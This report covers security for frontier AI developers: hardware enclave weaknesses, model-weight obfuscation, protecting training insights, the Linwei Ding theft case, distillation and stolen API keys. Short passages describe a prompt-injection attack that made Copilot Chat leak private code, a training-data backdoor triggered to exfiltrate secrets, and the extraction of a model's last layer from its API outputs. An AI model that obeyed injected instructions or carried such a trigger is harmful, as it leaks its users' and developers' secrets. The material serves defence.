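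The underlying problem is that the processors' memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data can repeatedly produce the same encrypted result. An earlier Intel design for personal computers avoided this, but protected only up to 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped that safeguard when it raised the limit to 1 TB for servers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it can't fix current processors with an update, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

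Intel and AMD both published advisories, according to SecurityWeek, but SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. Both consider physical attacks out of scope. They built these TEEs for data centers and expect the operator to keep attackers away from the machines. That is reasonable if the customer trusts the operator, but a developer that bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator still has to trust it with physical security. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 also include a TEE that protects against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD don't promise.

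An attacker needs less than $1,000 of equipment, which is within the budget of OC1, RAND's class for amateurs. Few amateurs can get into a guarded data center and take control of a server, so the practical barrier is now the data center's physical security and staff rather than the price of the equipment.

Some TEE users have responded by checking where a machine is. A stricter check accepts only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. A developer could do the same by registering every processor that may receive the key to the weights. This would keep out an attacker who bought a server and extracted its key at home, but it wouldn't stop someone who can tamper with a registered machine.

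### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing is still uncommon for running AI models, partly because it adds delay. They propose CloakLM, a program that requires no special hardware and makes copied memory harder to use.

Serving software usually places a model's weights in long, unbroken stretches of accelerator memory, in roughly the order the model uses them. A thief who copies the memory can therefore work out where each part of the model begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters each one across separate 2 MB blocks of memory, and can reshuffle the blocks while the model is running. It also fills the connection between the CPU and the accelerator with harmless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.

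Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without CloakLM, they could rebuild models of up to 11 GB from copied memory in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. Those 64 MB fill 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders, and the simulated thief had to try these orders until the model gave a known correct answer.

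The result depends on the thief having to guess the order. The weights inside each block are still readable, and a more skilled thief might work out from the numbers which blocks belong together. Jain and colleagues didn't test that. They aim to make rebuilding a model at least as costly as training an equivalent one, but an eight-hour test can't show that CloakLM achieves this.

The evidence about spying on the connection is weaker. Jain and colleagues had no hardware for intercepting the traffic, so they simulated it in software, and their target was a small yes-or-no classifier. Without CloakLM, they recovered the classifier exactly. With the layers shuffled, the recovered copy's accuracy fell from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than random guessing.

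CloakLM didn't measurably slow the models' answers when it shuffled the memory once every 1,500 steps, but shuffling more often did slow them. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. With the extra traffic, copying 48 GB took more than eight minutes instead of about 45 seconds. At that speed, a thief could copy 1 TB over a single connection in about three hours, so this part of the defence is useful mainly if someone notices the copying.

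CloakLM's biggest limitation is that it assumes the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are secure. A provider or intruder who controls them can look up where CloakLM has put each block. Confidential computing is meant to address this threat. Jain and colleagues recommend using the two together, since scattering the weights could make the unencrypted contents of accelerator memory less useful to a thief. CloakLM is only about 300 lines of code, so it may be worth adding, but it shouldn't replace a TEE.

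### Whether a provider's own people could take the weights

The limits of TEEs are central to a dispute about Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, whose threat model excludes "sophisticated insiders" with access to systems that process the weights. Critics asked whether this exclusion covers executives and data center staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft and, if not, whether Anthropic can stop them from stealing the weights.

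Someone replying from Anthropic's side interpreted the exclusion as covering people with authorized access to the weights. On this reading, Anthropic claims that ASL-3 should stop a cloud employee who can touch the machines but has no permission to use the weights. The person believed that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees, but admitted they did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. The reply is therefore only weak evidence that the protection works.

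The critics' main argument is that cloud companies physically control the machines. One critic expected that a moderately skilled security team with unlimited access to a typical rack could read the weights on it. This is an informed guess, but the research on TEEs makes it more plausible. Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with physical access and control of the software can cheaply defeat Intel's and AMD's protections, and the weights are unencrypted in the memory of NVIDIA's accelerators. Neither finding shows that anyone at a cloud provider has taken a customer's weights, or that an employee could spend long enough alone with a machine to do so.

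Defenders point to Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software that isolate customers on its cloud. Amazon designed it so that its staff cannot log in and read a customer's data, even for maintenance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon's service terms include this guarantee and that an outside company has verified it. That company, the security consultancy NCC Group, reported in 2023 that it found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims.

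This is good evidence that an ordinary Amazon administrator can't use normal management tools to read the weights. It is stronger than a promise that staff will follow the rules, because the design gives them no such tool to misuse. But it applies only to Amazon, and Anthropic also uses Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An operator without a login could still try to attack the hardware, and the lack of operator logins doesn't prove that Nitro would survive a physical attack. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on Intel and AMD systems, so their results don't establish whether Nitro is vulnerable.

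The evidence about staff is also less useful for judging the risk from a provider's leaders. A provider may divide access between technicians, who can open a server, and administrators, who can change its software but not enter the building. Senior executives might be able to order both to cooperate. Amazon both operates the machines and designs the system that is supposed to keep its operators out, so the developer relies on it in both roles.

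Stealing weights from a system like Nitro therefore looks difficult for a single cloud employee. A theft ordered by the provider's leaders, or by a government that can compel them, is harder to rule out on technical grounds. Several people would have to keep quiet, and the provider would risk losing its customers if anyone found out. A developer can make this kind of theft more difficult by running the key service itself, because the provider's leaders would then have to defeat the TEE instead of changing a setting in their own system.

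## Protecting training methods and research knowledge

Limiting the rate of outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a training method, even if the limit would make stealing a terabyte of weights take months. Two thousand pages of plain text are roughly 6 MB, which takes 48 seconds to send at 1 Mbit/s.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to cover methods from every stage of building and running a model, including architectures, ways of cleaning data, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and ways of running it faster. They exclude the weights, raw datasets and anything already public. When they analysed the discussions at their expert workshop, they also counted knowledge of what doesn't work, which could save a rival many failed experiments.

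### Where a method is kept and how it leaks

A developer has to consider the chat channels where people argue about whether a method works and the slides that summarize it for executives, as well as the code and experiment records. The companies that supply the chat and document software may also hold copies of the messages and slides.

How hard an insight is to keep secret depends on its size, how many people need it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Nobody can memorize a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. But workshop participants pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer can't assume its best ideas will be too large to steal.

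Screens are a surprisingly good source of sensitive information. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers tried to get such information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the person at the desk has to see the text.

AI coding assistants can also leak confidential code. An assistant that can search a company's whole code base may suggest lines from a project the engineer isn't authorized to see. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the assistant reads) to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and keys from private repositories.

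### What a year's lead is worth

For language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A developer whose methods are *t* months behind therefore needs 2^(*t*/8) times as much computing power for the same result. A one-year lag means 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as much, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to a threefold yearly gain.

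The eight-month figure is an average over years of uneven progress, and the data end in 2023, so the current rate could be quite different. The table shows how much the value of a one-year lead varies with that rate, for a training run that costs the leader $1 billion in computing.

| Halving time | Computing a rival needs if its methods are a year behind | Cost of matching the $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|
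| 6 months | 4 times as much | $4 billion |
| 8 months | 2.8 times as much | $2.8 billion |
| 12 months | Twice as much | $2 billion |

At the eight-month rate, stealing everything the leader knows would save the rival $1.8 billion on a run of this size. A single stolen technique would usually be worth much less. If the rival would have caught up by itself within two months, the theft gives it at most two months of progress, which cuts its computing bill by about 16 percent.

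The saving from a stolen training method recurs with every later model that uses it. A thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use a training recipe could sell it to someone who has them. Techniques for improving a finished model are cheaper to apply, and a small team could use them on a model whose weights are public.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese developer DeepSeek to illustrate how far good methods can make up for scarce hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the research before it, and analysts have estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

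### How RAND's experts judged the threats

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their study, published in July 2026, mainly on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, half of them remotely and in their own time, and the researchers interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged which attack methods each of RAND's five attacker classes could use and how well defences would work. They answered yes or no, and the researchers converted the totals into scores from 1 to 5. A high score therefore means many experts thought an attack was feasible, which isn't the same as a high chance of success.

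Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, and one listed AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, so they were better placed to judge how secrets leak than how secrecy affects research.

The researchers identified 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from RAND's work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching people or talking to them: drawing out a researcher in conversation, learning from former employees, recording from outside a building, planting devices inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less protected place when it encounters a certain phrase or date. Anthropic has shown that a hidden trigger like this can survive safety training, though the model in its experiment wrote insecure code and didn't steal anything.

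The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They were most worried about leaks through people. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner might ask a researcher why a recent training run went so well. The researcher is used to open discussion and may not know which details are secret, so they might answer, and no security software would record the conversation.

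### Five levels built around compartments

The study's central principle is compartmentalization. A developer divides its sensitive knowledge into separate areas, gives people access only to the areas they need, and controls what passes between areas. As a result, fewer places hold a complete method and fewer people could disclose it.

Suppose each person who knows a method has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. If 200 people know it, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If 20 people know it, the chance is about 10 percent. The 0.5 percent is invented, and the risks aren't really independent, but the comparison shows why the number of people who know a method matters so much.

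Each insight security level, from ISL1 to ISL5, builds on the protections for weights at the same level. A developer can still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

| Level | Main additions for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models kept off the public internet; monitoring software on important laptops and servers | Very small |
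| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; encrypted and centrally managed devices; a set procedure when staff leave | Small |
| ISL3 | Compartments with code words, member lists and their own confidentiality agreements; no personal devices or USB drives; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; networks without outside connections; soundproof rooms; travel rules and review of publications | Severe |
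| ISL5 | Nobody in more than one top compartment; no remote work; travel restrictions and living quarters on site | Security takes priority even during an outage |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have most of the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, and compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors do. The experts disagreed about some physical measures at ISL4 and ISL5. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these measures were worth the money.

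### One technique, from notebook to training cluster

Suppose a researcher finds that feeding data to a model in a different order reduces the computing a training run needs by a fifth. The change takes 30 lines of code. The researcher tries it in a notebook (a document that mixes code and results), puts it in a shared repository, and then runs it on the training cluster. The table shows who could see the code under the study's measures.

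| Stage | ISL2 | ISL3 | ISL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | The researcher, teammates, and anyone who can see the screen at home or on a train | Named members of the compartment, on company devices that restrict screenshots and copying | Named members in secure rooms or at approved locations, with two people needed to open the most sensitive material |
| Shared repository | Every team whose role gives it access, plus the administrators | Compartment members, plus administrators for a limited time and a recorded reason | Compartment members; encryption and the operating system keep out even privileged users from other compartments |
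| Training cluster | Engineers who can read the job's code, settings or logs | Compartment members; the system adds the secret code when the job starts and restricts or removes it afterwards | Compartment members, on a network with no outside connection that shares as little as possible with other compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put formal member lists at ISL2 in their overview but at ISL3 in their detailed requirements, which the table follows.

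At ISL2, the number of people who can see the technique probably grows most when the code enters the repository, because repository roles tend to cover whole teams. At ISL3, operations staff should be able to keep the training job running without opening the secret component. This takes extra engineering, since the training software has to work with a component that most of its maintainers can't read.

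No level stops a member of the compartment from memorizing 30 lines of code and telling a friend. ISL4 makes this riskier for the leaker by adding canary traps, which are false details planted in the material. If each person's copy contains a different false detail, a leaked copy reveals who leaked it. This works better for documents than for ideas, because someone who explains the method in their own words may leave out the false detail.

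People outside the compartment may also guess there is a secret when the next model costs a fifth less to train. The finished weights can reveal something about how the developer made them, so protecting the method also requires protecting the weights.

### The case against Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, stole its AI secrets without breaking in, by copying files from the company's network to his personal Google Cloud account. EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* reproduces the Justice Department's 2025 announcement of the expanded charges. According to the indictment, the files described Google's AI chips, its systems based on graphics processors, the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. They covered how to build the machines that train models, not how to make a particular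 model.

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates Ding's uploads from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. The expanded indictment alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 files, or about three a day. In December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload and less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. While still at Google, he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge several times to make it look as if Ding was in the office when he was in China.

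Three files a day wouldn't set off an alarm designed to detect a terabyte of weights leaving, and a list of permitted destinations might have included Google's own cloud service. ISL3 adds tools better suited to this kind of theft, including some that check outgoing files for sensitive content and others that look for changes in an employee's behaviour. These tools might also have missed Ding's theft, but they would have had almost a year to detect it.

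Accounts differ on how much Ding took. The Justice Department first alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files, and the expanded indictment doubled that number. Prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages at the trial. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a Reuters report of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets.

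According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers had argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. The jury rejected this defence, but other developers should take it seriously, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Member lists and sensitivity labels could therefore also help a developer in court.

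In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. According to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, he found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but he upheld the theft convictions. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months.

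The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" at the sentencing less than two weeks later. The first description is more worrying for a developer, because it means even a disorganized thief could carry on for nearly a year at one of the world's richest technology companies.

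Both sides are appealing. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction. On October 19, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department accuses MiraclePlus of providing Zhisuan's early funding, which MiraclePlus denies, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. These penalties may deter others, but they came years after the files had left Google and can't erase what anyone learned from them.

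### What secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strict protection to slow research and make collaboration harder, but they don't estimate by how much. A developer can still calculate the loss for an assumed slowdown. For example, if compartments slowed its research by a fifth, it would lose 2.4 months of progress a year. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, the developer would then need about 23 percent more computing for the same result after a year.

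Suppose the developer has a 12-month lead that a theft would erase. If the rules are certain to shorten that lead by 2.4 months, they are worthwhile only when they reduce the yearly chance of the theft by at least 20 percentage points. This calculation includes only the harm to the developer's lead. If the method could help someone build weapons, the harm to the public might justify stricter rules than the developer would choose for itself.

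The experts in the study disagreed strongly about this trade-off. Some wanted strict security and others stressed its expense, but most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive.

Restricting access would do more than delay research. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so the ISL5 rule that nobody may work in two top compartments would be especially hard to follow. A researcher investigating why a model deceives its users, for example, might not be allowed to know how colleagues trained it, even if the training is the cause. Errors may also go unnoticed for longer when fewer people can read the code.

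Compartments can also hide misconduct. ISL2 includes protected channels for staff to report security concerns, such as abuses by insiders. These channels matter more at the higher levels, because few people there can notice a problem and their colleagues may easily guess who reported it.

Secrecy can also keep safety methods from other companies. One of the study's examples of an insight worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who stole it before publication could have greatly improved the usability and alignment of every model they trained afterwards. Its inventors published it, so every developer could use it to make models follow people's wishes better. A rule that kept all valuable training methods secret would have confined it to one company.

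At ISL4, developers review what their staff publish. A reviewer whose job is to prevent leaks has little reason to approve a safety finding that reveals a training detail. Developers could give someone outside the security team a say in these decisions and set a deadline for them, so that findings don't stay unpublished just because nobody has made a decision.

### Deciding which insights to protect

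Because of these drawbacks, there is a good case for reserving stronger than basic protection for a few insights. A method probably deserves its own compartment if it saves a lot of computing, works for many models, leaves no trace in the product, and is unlikely to occur to a rival soon. A prompt format that any customer could work out doesn't deserve one, and neither does a technique its inventors will present at a conference next month.

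The framework estimates what it would take to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it, and they take no position on which insights should be public. They also don't assign security measures to particular types of insight, because the same method can exist as code, as a document and in someone's memory.

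Nobody can reliably tell early on which ideas will matter. In the example above, the technique was in an ordinary notebook before the researcher had any results that would justify special treatment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that protecting a few obviously valuable ideas may not be enough, since a small idea can be critical. A reasonable compromise is to apply ISL2 to all research, which adds little burden, and move an idea into an ISL3 compartment once a serious experiment confirms its value. Some ideas will leak before then, but the developer avoids putting hundreds of failed ones in ISL3 compartments.

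The developer also has to decide when protection ends. Once rivals have published a method, guarding it only hinders the developer's own staff. Each compartment could have an end date, after which it opens unless someone gives a reason to renew it. The developer could publish safety findings by default, unless someone can name the protected method that a finding would reveal.

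## Protecting deployment details and the customer interface

A developer can limit knowledge of a training method to twenty people, but it has to let strangers use the finished product. Anyone with an account can study the model's answers, and many customers run the developer's software on their own computers. Some deployment details will therefore become public however well the developer protects its cloud, so the developer's security shouldn't depend on keeping them secret.

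### What a working service reveals

| Detail | How outsiders learn it | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | By using it | Public |
| System prompt | Users get the model to repeat it | Public |
| Client software | It runs on the customer's computer | Public, even in compressed or scrambled form |
| Safeguards | Repeated attempts show what the service refuses | General design public; exact rules and thresholds private for as long as possible |
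| Architecture and size | Partly from outputs, speed and price | Private, but expect outsiders to infer some of it |
| Usage patterns and customer lists | Through a breach at the developer or a supplier | Secret |
| Customer traffic and access keys | Through breaches and careless publication | Secret, with keys that staff can replace quickly |

Developers lose little by treating the system prompt as public, and Anthropic publishes the prompts behind its Claude apps. A developer that includes a key or mentions an unannounced product in a prompt should expect a user to see that information.

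A safeguard that works only while nobody knows about it will fail soon after launch, so the developer should test its safeguards against people who know how they work. Keeping the exact thresholds private still makes sense, because an attacker who has to find them by trial and error will produce a series of refused requests that staff can notice.

Suppliers often hold copies of usage patterns, so these can leak even when the product itself doesn't reveal them. In November 2025, intruders at the analytics company Mixpanel exported the names, email addresses and approximate locations of OpenAI's API users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suffers a data leak after third-party analytics vendor Mixpanel was compromised*. OpenAI said the intruders got no passwords, API keys or chats. But the people listed probably hold valuable keys, which makes the list useful to thieves, and OpenAI warned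 the affected customers about phishing.

### Leaked code and restricted models

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine update. A debugging file in the package let anyone rebuild roughly half a million lines of code. Anthropic told news organizations that a packaging error, not a breach, had caused the leak, and that the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials. Customers already had the program in compressed form, so the leak mostly saved competitors the work of reconstructing the source code.

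Code that runs on the provider's own servers is more sensitive. In October 2026, an intruder at Railway, a company that hosts customers' applications, copied its source code repository and used the code to find an existing misconfigured permission. The permission led to a machine that could decrypt customers' secrets, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

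Published code can also contain keys. In 2025, Wiz checked 50 leading AI companies and reported that 65 percent had leaked working secrets on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. One company had left access tokens in a deleted copy of a repository. The tokens gave access to about a thousand private models, so this configuration leak could have led to the theft of model weights. Wiz tried to warn everyone affected, but in half the cases its message didn't get through or nobody answered.

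Outsiders have also gained access to models that a developer meant to restrict. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few people in a private online group had used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. The contractors who got a key to Anthropic's models that year also worked for outside companies. A developer that restricts a model therefore has to limit access at each supplier too, and remove a supplier's access when the work is finished.

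### Inferring a model's internals from its answers

Customers can sometimes learn more from a model's outputs than the developer intended. The best-known demonstration is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024).

A language model's last layer multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a weight matrix, *W*, to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. *W* has one row per token and *h* columns, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns, whatever the prompt. Someone who collects more than *h* complete lists will find that only *h* of them are linearly independent, which reveals *h*, the model's width. The same calculation recovers *W*, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

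Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the score of any token. By combining the two features, customers could find the probabilities of the other tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after researchers warned them. Providers can generally defend against this by offering only one of the features or neither, although some honest customers use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is.

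These results are now out of date, and the loss was small even then. Ada's last layer has about 51 million weights, while a large model today has hundreds of billions, and nobody can run a last layer alone. A developer should still review each new number that its interface returns, because its engineers may add one for convenience without noticing that outsiders can use it to measure the model.

### Distillation

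Someone who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its internals, because distillation can copy them from its answers alone.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three and hasn't published the records that would let others check the attribution.

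The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A per-account limit low enough to catch such a campaign would therefore also stop ordinary customers. Anthropic says it linked accounts by signs such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

Other companies have made similar claims. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), an analysis for Wiz, reports that in October 2026 OpenCode and CommandCode, which give programmers access to AI models, blamed break-ins at their own services on distillation attempts.

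Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from training on another model's answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The resulting models picked up ChatGPT's confident style and at first impressed human judges, but they barely improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

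DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model provides contrary evidence. DeepSeek trained a smaller open model, with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1. That model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error.

The two results are compatible because R1's examples included long worked solutions, and DeepSeek measured a skill that those solutions covered well. Distillation probably transfers a lot when the copier already has a good model, wants a particular skill and can see the reasoning. If so, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges could have been very valuable. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the number of examples in its own experiment, so they probably mattered less, though a small, well-chosen set can still help.

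People also dispute whether distillation is theft. The large developers' terms forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, so a customer who does it breaks a contract, and one who opens accounts under false names may also commit fraud. A claim of stolen intellectual property is weaker, because the US Copyright Office doesn't register text that a machine wrote by itself, and a developer can't easily call an answer a trade secret after selling it. Critics add that the developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

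A developer can make a model harder to copy through distillation by showing customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and by checking who is behind large accounts. But summaries make it harder for honest customers to see why the model went wrong, and the checks make small companies wait longer for access. Neither measure stops someone who uses a key stolen from a real customer, which is theft of access whether or not distillation itself is acceptable.

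### How criminals resell stolen access

A reseller collects stolen keys and puts a gateway in front of them. The reseller's subscribers send prompts to the gateway, which forwards each one using a key that still works, and the AI provider bills the key's owner. If the owner revokes the key, the gateway switches to another.

One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for what it advertises as unlimited use of the best models. Help Net Security reports that a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google's researchers believe Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. They also found that the thieves and the sellers are often different groups. A thief can therefore now profit from a key without having any use for an AI model.

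Some thieves search for AI services that their owners have left open. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that decoy systems run by the security company Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Other thieves steal ordinary cloud credentials and use them to switch on AI services that the victim had never used, so even a company without an AI product can get a huge AI bill.

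Old keys can also lead to unexpected bills. KPMG cites news reports that a default setting in Google Cloud can make old, publicly visible keys for services such as Maps work for Gemini too. In the reported case, thieves used the key of a three-person team in Mexico to run up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. The team normally paid $180 a month.

### The breaches of October and November 2026

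In autumn 2026, thieves targeted companies that store many customers' keys in one place. Wiz listed nine AI hosting and developer platforms that had disclosed incidents in October. Its count reached 14 by early November, according to Infobae, and later rose to 15. Wiz found no flaw shared by all the platforms and too little evidence to blame a single group. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its breach.

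The intruders mostly wanted environment variables, which are settings that a platform passes to a customer's program when it starts. Programmers often keep passwords and API keys in them. Database logs at Railway showed that the intruder searched for variables with names typical of AI keys and favoured customers who had stored many variables. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) states that the breach affected at most 1.85 percent of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway estimates that thieves used the stolen keys to run up $740,000 in charges.

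Read and McCarthy followed two stolen company keys, which they traced to one of the breached platforms. They don't name the platform. The table shows what happened to the key in the first case and which measures might have helped at each stage.

| Time | What the thieves did | What could have stopped or revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | Made one call from a home internet address; a request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, and one for Opus 5.5 worked | Accepting the key only from the platform's own addresses; an alert on the failed request |
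| The next four days | Made 14 to 120 calls a day to check that the key still worked | An alert on any unfamiliar address or program, however little it uses |
| Day four | Tried one call on each of many models; a few hours later, checked the account's limits | Allowing only the models that the customer's product needs |
| 22 seconds after checking the limits | Began bulk use | A spending limit that cuts off the key |
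| The following 30 hours | Made about 800,000 calls, of which about 90 percent succeeded | Revoking the key, which finally ended the abuse |

The second key had tighter restrictions, and bulk use began only after seven days. A single address then made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. At list prices, the two cases together probably cost over $100,000.

In November, Fireworks corrected its earlier statement that it had found no evidence of access to models or training data. Customers who had used that statement to decide what to check had to start again.

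Notion, which makes a workspace app, then found that intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its workspaces through Fireworks (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). Fireworks found no leak from its live model service, which by default doesn't keep prompts or answers, according to 杨. Both findings may be correct, because Notion had also used Fireworks to categorize material for a feature that shows customers how they use AI, and such jobs can need stored copies of conversations. A promise not to keep live traffic doesn't cover copies that a customer uploads for another purpose.

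The Cursor case shows that even a key with limited access can do damage. The key stolen from Fireworks could only read a single storage area, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. That area held session records, mostly from 2025, and some still contained passwords. The theft led to a tampered extension that stayed in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Cursor could have avoided this by searching the records for credentials before sharing them and by deleting old records.

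### Making a stolen key less useful

Any supplier that holds a key can lose it, so a company should decide in advance how much a thief could do with each key.

The easiest protection in Wiz's two cases would have been a rule limiting which addresses requests could come from. Both keys had previously been used heavily from the platform's machines, but the thief's first test came from a home connection, so the rule would have rejected it. Such a rule is less effective if the thief can send requests from inside the platform, or if all the platform's customers share the same addresses.

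A key should also give access only to the models and regions that a product needs. In the first of Wiz's cases, the thieves could use the key to send requests to data centers around the world, and they spread the load so widely that the service slowed only about 6 percent of calls. In the second, a restricted key still allowed more than a million successful calls, so each key also needs limits on request rate and spending.

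The Mexican team normally spent $180 a month, or about $6 a day. A limit of $20 a day would have allowed more than three times that. The thieves could then have spent at most $60 instead of $82,000, because 48 hours can fall across no more than three calendar days. The limit works only if the provider refuses further requests once it is reached, since a budget email may arrive overnight and billing figures can lag by hours.

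A hard limit can also shut down a successful product on its busiest day. A company with unpredictable demand could set the limit several times higher and have someone on call who can raise it. It should set the limit for unused AI services to zero and send an alert if anyone switches one on.

Alarms based on volume would have missed the early signs. A few dozen extra calls go unnoticed in a large company's traffic, and Google's researchers also saw thieves test keys with requests too small to set off alerts. A better alarm goes off when the account does something it has never done before, such as making calls from a new program, requesting an unfamiliar model, or calling twenty models once each. A strict version of this alarm will go off falsely whenever engineers try something new, but they can register their tests beforehand. In the two cases Wiz followed, an alert on the first call would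 have given the owners four days to act in one and seven in the other.

### Replacing keys before the thieves use them

Customers can't rely on the platform to warn them before a thief tests their keys. Railway's engineers learned of the intruder at 13:58 UTC on October 20, but the company didn't publish its first notice until about 31 hours later. Northflank, another hosting platform, took a little over two hours after its first alarm to tell customers to assume that someone had decrypted all their variables, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Northflank*. Even that warning would have come too late to stop a thief from testing keys within 30 minutes, though early enough to prevent bulk use days later.

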